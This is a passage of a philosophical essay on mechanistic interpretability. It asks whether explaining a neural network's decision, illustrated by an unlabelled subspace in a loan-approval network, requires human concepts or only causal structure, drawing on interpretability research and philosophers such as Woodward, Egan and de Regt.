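*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, later found that some networks trained on the same task also place numbers on circles but then average the two points instead of adding their angles. So we can label the stored values correctly and still not know what the network does with them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the original account to other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. Stander, Yu and colleagues then studied networks trained on rearrangements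 and described a different algorithm, so even researchers using the vocabulary of mathematics did not agree on one description. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that several mid-sized language models store numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and proposed that the models add by a similar rotation. Their result makes it less likely that the original finding applies only to a toy network.

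### Chess concepts learned from examples

People can sometimes learn to use a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that is useful for some task. In practice, they check for one by seeing whether another player can learn and use it, which doesn't require a label.

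They looked for a direction in AlphaZero's activation space to represent each concept. For concepts about plans that unfold over several moves, positions in the line of play AlphaZero chose had to score higher along the direction than positions in weaker lines. Among the directions that satisfied such constraints, they picked the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions that involve few units.

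Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. The first filter kept only concepts with information unique to AlphaZero's own games. Those games produced internal states that spanned more dimensions than those from human games, even though the human games were more varied as inputs. The second filter kept only concepts that helped another AI agent with no prior knowledge of them.

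They turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices on examples of the same concepts, and then took another test. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

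The study was small, and Schut and colleagues compared the players with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts were also less foreign than they might have been, because the teachability filter had removed those that another machine couldn't learn, and those that remained often combined familiar chess ideas, though in ways that went against traditional principles. A concept direction also doesn't screen off the rest of the network, since many other things affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

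Still, the experiment suggests a test for the bank. The researcher could show loan officers several hundred applications with their positions on her graph, then ask them to place new ones. If the officers did well, her two coordinates would not represent an alien concept, even if none of them could explain how they did it.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who warned against the name "sentiment neuron", propose coining new words for machine concepts. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another their variety. People already understand both concepts, so the demonstrations show that training can give a word a chosen meaning, but not that it can capture a concept nobody has named.

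In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim ask the model what the new word means. The model's description could be wrong, so they test it by replacing the word with the description in a prompt. If the model behaves as it did with the word, the description has captured at least the word's effect.

A researcher with an opaque subspace in a language model could adapt this method. She would choose training texts only by their coordinates in the subspace, train a new word on them, and ask the model to define it. But some descriptions in the follow-up contained what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, words that affect the model much as the new word does but seem to people to be unrelated to it. A description can therefore pass the test and still be uninformative to a human reader. The new word has a similar limitation,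 because people can use it to refer to a component and control it before they understand it.

### Names from a variable's causes and effects

The bank's network has no vocabulary to extend, but its components have causes and effects. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use such relationships to suggest names for unnamed variables. In one example, six of the twelve channels of data recorded from a car have names. One method, which asked a language model to describe the data, gave the name "pitch rate" to both an unnamed channel and another channel. The new method, CausalBridge, inferred from the measurements that the unnamed channel was affected by vertical acceleration, affected the pitch rate, and was unrelated to the steering angle. It correctly named the channel "longitudinal acceleration".

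CausalBridge first infers a causal graph from the measurements without using any names. It then gives each variable a vector that represents its meaning. It keeps the vectors of named variables fixed and adjusts the others to fit the graph, so that a variable's meaning is related to those of its causes and unrelated to those of variables it is independent of. A language model then turns each adjusted vector into a name.

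Geiger, Harding and Icard give a philosophical reason to expect this to work. In their example, the variable for matching faces gets its meaning from its place between inputs and an output whose meanings are already settled.

Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy by withholding between 20% and 90% of the known names in five questionnaires and several robot and vehicle datasets. With half the names withheld, CausalBridge was 2.2 times as accurate as the strongest alternative on the car's channels. In the questionnaires, it also named hidden variables, such as the interest that leads someone to answer several questions similarly. There it was 1.5 times as accurate as the strongest alternative with 20% of the names withheld, and 1.9 times as accurate with 75% withheld. On the robot and vehicle data, its lead narrowed when 90% of the names were withheld.

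All these variables had correct names for the method to recover, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet applied it to the features of neural networks. The method also favours vectors close to English phrases, so it would probably produce a plausible name even for a component that had no adequate one. The bank's researcher could use the method to generate hypotheses, but she would still have to test each name. The entries on the application form would be the named variables, and she could measure most of the causal links directly by editing applications and swapping coordinates.

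### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the parts of a model's activity that the model could put into words. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring each activation's average effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. The representations it finds make up what Gurnee et al. call the J-space, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe as a "reportable subframe" within a band of intermediate layers.

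The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone reading a sentence, who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the circuits adjusting her posture at the same time.

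If language models resemble brains in this respect, much of their activity lies outside the J-space, and asking a model about it is unlikely to produce a label. But people may still be able to label it. Physiologists have worked out by experiment how the inner ear helps keep the body upright, though nobody can describe this from introspection. A component outside the J-space is one the model is not about to put into words, but it need not represent an alien concept.

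A component inside the J-space may still need a better label. The lens finds words that an activation makes more likely, and a component can push a model towards a word without representing what the word means. The bank's network is an extreme case because "approve" and "refuse" are its only outputs. The same technique could describe each of that network's components only by how much it favoured one answer over the other, which the researcher already knows.

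### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the concepts a machine understands with those its human interpreter understands. People may lack some of the machine's concepts only because nobody has learned them yet, and could acquire them through effort, translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts are the ones people cannot effectively translate into human terms.

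Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligent system, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, memory aids and other tools, so a concept whose definition is hundreds of pages long would not automatically count as alien.

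They think that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no arguments that either form is true. The principle applies to systems within an "explanatory complexity class", but nobody has yet specified what such a class is or how to measure "most" of a system's behaviour, and no experiment could settle whether the principle is true until someone does.

The evidence for optimism consists mainly of successes. The network that did modular addition on a circle looked strange until someone found the right mathematics, and grandmasters learned ideas that AlphaZero had developed without human help. But both cases were favourable, because mathematicians already understood modular addition completely and the chess study kept only concepts that had proved teachable.

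However, Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the subspaces they found in GPT-2. The machine-only synonyms suggest that models sometimes group words in ways that people don't. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a network would misclassify them, perhaps taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled the images with the network's wrong answers. To a person, these images looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on them recognised unaltered images far better than chance. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them.

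This is good evidence that networks use patterns foreign to human perception. It doesn't show that the patterns are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because people can understand things they can't perceive, such as radio waves. A failed search for a label doesn't show that a concept is alien either, because someone may still find a label, which would prove that it isn't. The researcher at the bank can therefore call her subspace opaque, but she would need much more evidence to call it alien.

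Whether a concept can be understood also depends on who is trying to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation is relative to the concepts its audience already has. An idea that four of the world's best chess players can learn from examples is not alien, but nearly everyone else may still be unable to understand it. Similarly, a few experienced loan officers might learn to read the researcher's graph, while the man whose application the network refused could not understand it.

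## The case that an explanation needs concepts people can grasp

The view that explanations need human concepts has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a researcher who can't label her coordinates hasn't explained the refusal at all. On the weak version, she has explained it, but she and the applicant understand it less well than they would with labels.

If the strong version is right, an opaque component is only a lead and it is too early to publish it as an explanation, but if only the weak version is right, a researcher can publish the explanation now and improve it later.

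Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a standard he calls decomposability, which is close to the strong version. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree for patients could qualify if each branching point matched a plain description, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous features does not qualify. Lipton warns against accepting this standard blindly, because people can understand what an input means and still draw the wrong conclusion from its weight. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

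Four arguments support the view that explanations need human concepts, but they don't all support the same version of it.

### The argument from full access

Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine scientists who can record and alter any activity in a living brain with unlimited precision. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that these scientists would still be far from explaining thought. People who study neural networks already have this kind of access. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) points out that someone with a network's weights could trace how thousands of units respond to a new image and predict how the network will classify it. That person might still not know why the classification was correct, or how much each unit contributed to it.

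The argument runs as follows:

1. People already know, or can look up, every low-level causal fact about a neural network.
2. They still don't understand why it behaves as it does.
3. So what they lack is not more causal facts but an account in concepts they can grasp.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor that ran early video games. They could record and disable any transistor, and they found some that only one of the games needed. That does not make them the transistors for that game, because a transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game. Even with nearly perfect data, the methods did not reveal how the chip was organised.

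The inference is weak because the premises concern low-level causal facts, but the conclusion covers all causal facts. Higher-level causal facts follow from the weights as theorems follow from axioms, and someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing its theorems. At the bank, the weights always determined whether two coordinates screened off the rest of the layer, but nobody knew that these coordinates did so until the researcher searched for the subspace and tested it.

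Compression may therefore be what people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is connected with the ability to compress. On their account, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter explanation from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. An unlabelled subspace can provide such an explanation. The researcher needs 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 numbers to locate her subspace in the layer, and a few more to separate approvals from refusals. With these she can predict what all the later layers will do. By comparison, each of those layers has nearly 17 million weights if it connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others.

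Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a caution that counts against this reply. A zip file compresses a document, but it's not obvious that having the zip file helps anyone understand the document better. They conclude that explanations are compressions that help people understand. The researcher's graph seems to do this, because she can read it directly. The 8,192 numbers that turn a layer's state into a point on the graph are more like the zip file, since she needs a computer to use them. Her summary also leaves out the earlier layers, which turn an application into that state.

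Creel calls knowledge of the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs "functional transparency", and she distinguishes it from being able to say which component is responsible for a success or failure. One of her examples is a political science model in which a strong economy predicts that the governing party will win re-election. The correlation is fairly robust, but critics say it isn't a satisfying theory until someone explains the processes behind it. The researcher has found more than a correlation, because her swaps show that the coordinates cause the answer. But she knows only the rules that lead from the coordinates to the answer, so she still lacks full functional transparency.

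So the full-access argument refutes the idea that any complete list of causes is a good explanation. It doesn't establish the strong version, because a label is only one of the things that could provide what such a list lacks. The microprocessor's designers understand it in terms of registers and adders, concepts that engineers invented for machines. The argument gives the weak version some support, because a good label can compress more than an unlabelled subspace. If one coordinate tracked whether an applicant had spent two years in his present job, that phrase would also summarise much of what the earlier layers do.

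### The argument from understanding as an ability

In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating a gas makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls of a closed container harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A student can work this out without any numbers. De Regt later developed the proposal into a general account, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them.

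Applied to neural networks, the argument has three premises:

1. To understand a behaviour, people must be able to tell roughly what would happen in new cases without calculating each one.
2. They can do this only with quantities whose meaning they grasp.
3. Nobody grasps the meaning of an opaque component.
4. So nobody understands a behaviour by tracing it to an opaque component.

Labels don't guarantee this ability. Lipton discusses a related and in some ways stricter requirement, simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every calculation in a model within a reasonable time. He concludes that linear models and decision trees are not inherently transparent, because a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model with ten thousand clearly named inputs might satisfy decomposability, yet nobody could hold it in mind. Creel objects that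 working through a calculation is little evidence that someone understands the whole model, since they might have followed only one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

The more serious objection is to the second premise. People often learn to reason with quantities that have no everyday meaning. Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" in 1865 for a quantity he defined in terms of heat and temperature. Nobody could see or feel it, and Ludwig Boltzmann only later explained it in terms of the possible arrangements of molecules. Engineers still learned to use it, and from 1904 they could read off how much work steam would do in a turbine from Richard Mollier's charts, which have entropy as one axis.

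The researcher's graph is a similar kind of chart. She can see without calculation that an application deep in the refusal region would need a large change to be approved, and that small changes matter most near the line. She can also predict that moving two applications to the same point will give them the same answer. She can recognise these consequences, as de Regt's criterion requires, without having names for the axes.

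However, entropy had advantages that her coordinates lack. Physicists could relate it to heat and temperature, which they could already measure, and could apply it to every engine. The bank's coordinates belong to one layer of one network, and the bank may discard them when it next replaces the network. People therefore have less opportunity and less reason to practise with them.

More importantly, she can reason from a point on the graph to the network's answer, but she has to run the network to find out where a new application falls. An intelligible theory lets people avoid that case-by-case calculation. Loan officers who had learned to place new applications on the graph would have the skill she lacks, with or without a word for it. The argument therefore supports a requirement for usable concepts more than a requirement for labels.

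A label also connects a component with everything else people know, which practice with a graph can't easily do. Lipton describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less treatment and the prediction would have become false. A doctor who sees the word "asthma" can suspect this problem at once, but one who saw only a point on an unlabelled axis would have had no reason to, even after learning to predict the model's output perfectly.

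This is good evidence for the weak version. Understanding in de Regt's sense depends on who is trying to understand and what skills they have, and it comes in degrees. The researcher has some understanding of how the network decides and would have more with a label. To establish the strong version, someone would have to show that an explanation must give full understanding, and almost no explanation in science does.

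### The argument from representation

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up a common view of the mind in the slogan "no computation without representation". On this view, a process counts as a computation only if its states stand for something, and what they stand for helps to determine which computation it is. Michael Rescorla has defended the more limited claim that this holds for many important computations in cognitive science. Oron Shagrir has argued that what a physical system's states stand for determines which of several possible computations it is performing.

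Shagrir illustrates the problem with a device much like this one. It has two inputs and one output, and each can be at a low, medium or high voltage:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both high | High |
| Both low | Low |
| Any other combination | Medium |

Suppose high voltage means "yes" and both low and medium voltages mean "no". The output is "yes" only when both inputs are "yes", so the device computes AND. If medium voltage also means "yes", the output is "yes" whenever at least one input is "yes", so the device computes OR. The table lists everything the device does but doesn't determine which of the two functions the device computes.

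For an opaque component, the argument goes:

1. What a system computes depends on what its states represent.
2. The discovery of an opaque component doesn't reveal what its states represent.
3. So the discovery doesn't reveal what the system is computing.
4. To explain a behaviour computationally, a researcher has to say what the system is computing.
5. So she has not yet explained the behaviour computationally.

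Frances Egan rejects the first premise if "represent" refers to ordinary content, such as edges, faces or income. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and other work, she argues that a computational theory identifies a process by the mathematical function it computes. One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of the visual system computes a particular function of the light intensities across an image. The function smooths the image and measures how sharply the intensity changes. The same mechanism would still compute that function if its input came from sounds in some other creature. On her view, the mathematics provides the explanation, and the statement that the mechanism detects the edges of objects is a "gloss" that helps people see how the mathematics contributes to vision in an ordinary environment.

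Her view fits the network that adds numbers modulo 113. The mathematics of rotation explains how that network finds the right answer, and nobody has to decide whether its internal states represent numbers, angles or hours on a clock. The view also fits neural networks better than it fits Shagrir's device, at least at the level of individual units. A researcher has to choose how to turn the device's voltages into "yes" and "no", but a network's states are already numbers. She has to choose how to group those numbers only when she replaces them with a simpler model whose variables have fewer values.

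But Egan's explanations still depend on people understanding something. Mathematicians understood the functions in her examples, such as addition, independently of any device that computes them, and this is a large part of why those functions explain anything. The subspace in the three-unit network obeyed the rule z′ = 0.8z, which anyone who knows what steady decay looks like can understand. At the bank, a straight line describes the step from the two coordinates to the answer, but the researcher knows the function from the application to the coordinates only as a long list of weights. Egan's reply therefore shows that an explanation can do without everyday concepts, but not that it can do without human concepts altogether.

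The argument from representation also has a gap that doesn't depend on Egan. Its first premise is about what a state represents, not whether people can say what that is. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a common view in philosophy that an internal state often gets its content from its causal role. If that is right, an opaque component may already have a definite content, and the network may be performing a definite computation, though nobody can yet describe either in words. The missing label would then mean that people don't know what the content is, rather than that the computation is incomplete.

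Content can still be more useful than the word "gloss" suggests, because a claim about what a state represents can predict what will happen on untested inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard return to the task with two pairs of shapes and faces, and suppose that a child who solves it has a state that represents whether the faces match. If the state represents sameness, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, the state represents at most sameness among faces. The researcher at the bank can't make such a prediction about a new kind of applicant, because she doesn't know what her coordinates would have in common across old and new applicants.

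This argument comes closest to supporting the strong version, but only for computational explanations. If computations depend on content, then someone who can't state the content hasn't finished explaining the behaviour as a computation. They may still have explained it causally, by showing which internal values determined the answer and how. The strong version therefore also needs the premise that every explanation of a network's behaviour must be computational, which none of these philosophers has to accept.

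### The argument from audience

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) start *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* by observing that explanations are acts of communication, typically answers to someone's question. In one of their examples, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. A neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why it happened. He would learn as much about the causes of fires from being told about the drought as about the thatch, but he is wondering whether to replace his roof, so "because it had a thatched roof" is more useful to him.

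They measure the quality of an explanation by how much it improves the listener's choices:

goodness = Σ π(a | m) R(a) − Σ π(a) R(a)

Here m is the explanation, and each sum runs over the actions a available to the listener. R(a) is the benefit of action a in the listener's actual situation. The listener chooses a with probability π(a | m) after hearing the explanation and π(a) without it. An explanation scores zero if it leaves the listener's choices as good as before, and below zero if it makes them worse.

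From this account it is a short step to an argument for labels:

1. An explanation is something that one person communicates to another.
2. Its quality depends on what the listener can do with it.
3. Most listeners can do nothing with the value of an opaque component.
4. So a statement of that value is a poor explanation for most listeners.

To see how the measure works, suppose the researcher has found a label for her subspace, which tracks how long an applicant has been in his current job. The refused applicant can stay in his job longer before he reapplies or save more money, but only staying longer will help. An engineer who wants to correct the network must choose which of two subspaces to edit, and only one of them controls the answer. For both the applicant and the engineer, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0. Without an explanation they can only guess, so each has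 an expected benefit of ½. The table shows the goodness of two possible explanations.

| Explanation | For the applicant | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| "Your application had these values in this subspace" | 0 | ½ |
| "You had been in your job for less than two years" | ½ | 0 |

The coordinates don't help the applicant, because he still has to guess, and the label alone doesn't help the engineer, because she can't learn from it where in the network to intervene. Neither explanation is better in itself. The main reply to the argument from audience is therefore that some people need labels for some purposes, but it doesn't follow that explanation as such requires them.

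Harding and colleagues make a similar point with an old example of a fatal road accident. A doctor attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. They say that all four describe parts of one larger causal model. The best part to mention depends on who is listening, such as a jury deciding on a verdict or a team designing the next carriage.

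Their account also separates whether a statement is an explanation from how good an explanation it is. On their analysis, "The house burned because the roof was thatched" is true if the thatch was an actual cause of the fire. This causal content, which they take from interventionist accounts of explanation, determines whether an answer counts as an explanation, while its usefulness affects only how it compares with other explanations. So if the applicant's coordinates caused the refusal, the researcher explains it by giving him those coordinates, although her explanation has a goodness of zero. The account therefore supports the weak version and conflicts with the strong one.

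Sometimes a label affects only how hard a statement is to understand. Harding and colleagues consider a fire caused by a short circuit that was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" name the same cause, but most listeners would find the second harder to interpret. The second would be better for a listener who knew about the event but not the term "short circuit". Similarly, a short name for a subspace can spare researchers from having to identify it from a list of 8,192 numbers, whether or not the name describes what the subspace represents.

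Some philosophers would reject the argument's first premise. Harding and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who thinks philosophers should look past how scientists communicate to the explanatory facts themselves. He compares studying communication to studying atmospheric distortion, which is worthwhile for an astronomer because it helps her see the stars. On his view, a fact about the bank's network could explain the refusal even if nobody ever communicated it.

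Labels are hard to avoid, though, when people need to challenge a decision. Lipton notes that the European Union's data protection rules, then new, suggested that people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision. He infers that a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable claims and offer a natural way to dispute them. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused him because he had been in his job too short a time, he can produce a contract that proves otherwise. If he learns only his coordinates, he can ask the bank to run the network again, but he can't dispute what they imply about him, because nobody knows what they represent.

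An explanation can also help one party at another's expense. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model partly because people could interpret it. Its inputs include the ratio of a person's debt to their available credit. Someone who knows this can improve their score by requesting a higher credit limit and spending as before. They are no better able to repay a loan, so the score may become less reliable for the lender.

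Harding and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their model assumes the listener already knows which variables exist and is uncertain only about their values and how they affect one another. They note that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener has never heard of. An unlabelled coordinate is such a variable, and it could become more useful to a listener with experience. For example, a loan officer who had learned to read the graph might use two numbers she once found meaningless to decide which applicants to call in for an interview.

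## The case that causal structure is enough

A loan officer who works from the graph knows what would change the network's answer but not what the coordinates mean. Interventionists, philosophers who define causes by what would happen if someone intervened on them, count that knowledge as an explanation even without labels.

### Explaining by saying what would have been different

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a minimal condition for causation. A variable X causes a variable Y, in given circumstances, if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. A causal explanation of Y describes Y's causes and how Y depends on them. The explanation is deeper if it can be used to answer more questions about when Y would have been different.

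Suppose the bank's network approves an application whenever z₁ + 2z₂ is more than 1, where z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates. The refused applicant is at (0.2, 0.1), so his total is 0.4. If his first coordinate had been 0.9, the total would have been 1.1 and the network would have approved him. Raising both coordinates by 0.1 would have brought the total to only 0.7, so the network would still have refused him. It would also have refused him whatever values the rest of the layer had held.

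Woodward insists that an explanation must make such answers explicit. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons and presumably implies superconductivity. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later showed which factors it depends on. For the same reason, a network's weights don't explain a refusal by themselves, but the researcher's inequality shows what the answer depends on.

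This standard doesn't require labels. Woodward even says that someone can exhibit a derivation that people can't follow, because producing a derivation is objectively different from claiming that one exists, as with mathematical proofs. But the inequality can be used to answer only questions about the coordinates. The applicant can't learn from it whether a higher salary would have helped, so the researcher's explanation starts partway through the network.

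### When finer detail adds nothing

The 4,096 unit values contain everything the two coordinates contain and much more, but that doesn't necessarily make them a better explanation of the refusal. Woodward's argument starts from a standard example in philosophy, a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, the scarlet colour causes the peck, since a blue target would have had no effect. But "the target was red" is more informative than "the target was scarlet", because it also implies that the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one.

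Once an experimenter has made the target red, its exact shade makes no difference. Woodward generalises this relation under the name conditional irrelevance. It holds between coarse variables X, fine variables Y and an effect E under three conditions:

- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
- With X fixed, no intervention on Y that is consistent with the value of X changes E.

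When all three hold, an explanation of E in terms of X is autonomous, meaning it can leave out Y. This is screening off again, defined by interventions instead of probabilities.

An autonomous subspace meets these conditions. Let X be the two coordinates, Y the values of the individual units and E the network's answer. Swapping the coordinates changes the answer. Changing a unit can also change it, usually by moving the coordinates. But a change to the units that leaves the coordinates fixed affects only the complement, so the answer stays the same. Closure is the same condition with the next value of the coordinates as the effect. All of this is true whether or not a researcher finds a name for the subspace.

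The third condition is demanding. Thousands of different activation states may lead to a refusal, but a summary of them is autonomous only if every variation it leaves out is irrelevant. Woodward does accept approximate cases, such as a gas whose large-scale behaviour depends on its temperature, pressure and volume for all but a few extraordinary arrangements of its molecules. Similarly, a subspace can count as autonomous if the variation it leaves out has only a small effect.

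The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that interventionists should always prefer the more detailed explanation, because it represents more of the features on which the effect depends. Woodward replies that the effect doesn't depend on the extra features once the coarse variables are fixed. He claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than a detailed one would be if someone managed to write it out. That is enough for a defender of opaque components, who needs to show that the coordinates explain the answer, but not that they are the best explanation of it.

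Whether a suitable coarse variable exists depends on the system. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that if every microscopic detail mattered, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks. Every detail could matter in a neural network too, in which case no small subspace would screen off the rest. A researcher who finds a subspace that does has therefore discovered something about how the network is organised.

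Woodward recommends adding finer detail if it still matters. He thinks some psychological explanations also need facts about the brain, because these facts make a difference even after the psychological variables are fixed. If the bank's network relies on something else for self-employed applicants, the researcher should add a third coordinate, whether or not she can name it.

### A lever is not yet an explanation

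Someone can change a network's answer by pushing its state in some direction without knowing why it normally gives its original answer. Similarly, a driver can know that turning the key starts the car and be unable to explain how the engine works. Woodward would partly agree, since he treats his condition for causation as a minimum that even a poor explanation can meet.

If manipulating a component changes a network's behaviour, that shows only what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. They distinguish this from causal role and organisation, and use zebra finches to illustrate how little relevance may show. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The brief silencing disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does.

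To identify a component's causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend interventions for which rival accounts predict different results, including predictions about what should stay the same. Three accounts of the bank's coordinates might be:

| Account | Raise a low coordinate | Set z₁ to 3 and z₂ to −0.5 | Change only the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds them up, counting z₂ twice | Can produce approval | Approval | No effect |
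| Either one can veto the loan if it is negative | Can produce approval | Refusal | No effect |
| They switch on a check of savings recorded elsewhere in the layer | Can produce approval | Depends on the savings | Changes some answers |

All three accounts predict that raising a low coordinate can turn a refusal into an approval, so this result would show that the coordinate matters but not what role it plays. The other two tests distinguish the accounts. If the coordinates screen off the complement, that rules out the savings check, because on that account the complement would matter for some applications. Setting the first coordinate high and the second low distinguishes the remaining two accounts. If the network approves, a high first coordinate can make up for a low second one.

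The researcher can do all this without knowing whether z₁ has anything to do with income. The other half of the role is what sets the coordinates, and for that she can use her record of how each entry on the form moves an application's point, although she won't be able to summarize this record in a short phrase if the component is opaque.

Organisation is how several roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Both halves of the region show activity that predicts the coming movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either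 half could therefore keep the preparation going and help to restore the other.

"Preparing a movement" was an adequate label for the activity under all three hypotheses, so it took interventions to reveal how the activity was organised. The bank researcher, by contrast, knows the coordinates' role but has no label for them. Her explanation is incomplete because she hasn't worked out how the other layers produce and use the coordinates, and naming the coordinates wouldn't help her do that.

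### The formal condition

Woodward's account applies to individual causal claims. Researchers use causal abstraction to argue that a whole network works like a simpler model. It requires the network and the model to respond alike to a set of interventions.

Call the network L and the simpler model H. Run(L) is the list of values that all the network's variables take when it runs, and Run(Lᵢ) is the list after an intervention i. Two maps connect the network to the model. The state map τ translates values in the network into values of the model's variables, which is the job of an alignment map. The intervention map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. H is an abstraction of L if

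τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in the chosen set. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and performs it on the simple model. If both routes always lead to the same result, the maps commute.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network for the task about pairs of shapes and faces. Two of its hidden units compare the shapes, which are coded as 0 or 1. One unit subtracts the second code from the first and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The other does the same with the codes in the opposite order. The two units therefore hold (0, 0) when the shapes match and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they don't. The state map translates equal values as "same" and unequal values as "different", so it discards which shape had the higher code.

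Suppose both pairs match, so the correct answer is yes. An experimenter sets the two units to (1, 0). The network now answers no, because one pair appears to differ and the other doesn't. In the simple model, the corresponding intervention sets the shape variable to "different". The answer is again no, so the maps commute for this intervention.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, so Geiger, Harding and Icard let a researcher re-describe the network's variables before grouping them, as long as the new description loses no information. Rotating the axes is one example. They then propose "no computation without abstraction", the principle that a system implements a computational model only if the model is an abstraction of the system under some such re-description.

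They offer the principle as a necessary condition for implementing a computation, and suggest that readers can take it as an account of "syntactic" implementation, which concerns only the pattern of causes and effects. This account leaves open whether a system must also represent the right things to implement a computation in a fuller sense. They are inclined to think the condition is also sufficient, although it may be too easy to meet if every re-description is allowed.

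The bank's subspace fits this scheme. The simple model has an application, two variables Z₁ and Z₂, and an answer. The state map reads off the coordinates, and the intervention map turns a swap in the network into a new setting of Z₁ and Z₂. Researchers usually choose variables they already understand for the simple model, but the definition would work equally well with arbitrary letters.

If someone wants to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what they could demand beyond causal structure. But people usually also want to know what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang, Tao and colleagues, who found that locating causal variables inside language models helped to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task. A price-comparison task, for example, might be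 altered to use Turkish lira. Those variables had labels, but the bank researcher has no label for her coordinates, so she has to test them again on each new kind of applicant.

### Earlier defences of syntactic explanation

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar view of computation. He described an abstract machine, the combinatorial state automaton, whose state has several parts. Its rules specify how the parts' current values and any input determine their next values and the output. A physical system implements the machine if it divides into suitable parts whose causal relations match these rules. His definition of implementation does not include meaning. In his view, computation helps to explain thought because it describes the causal organisation that produces behaviour.

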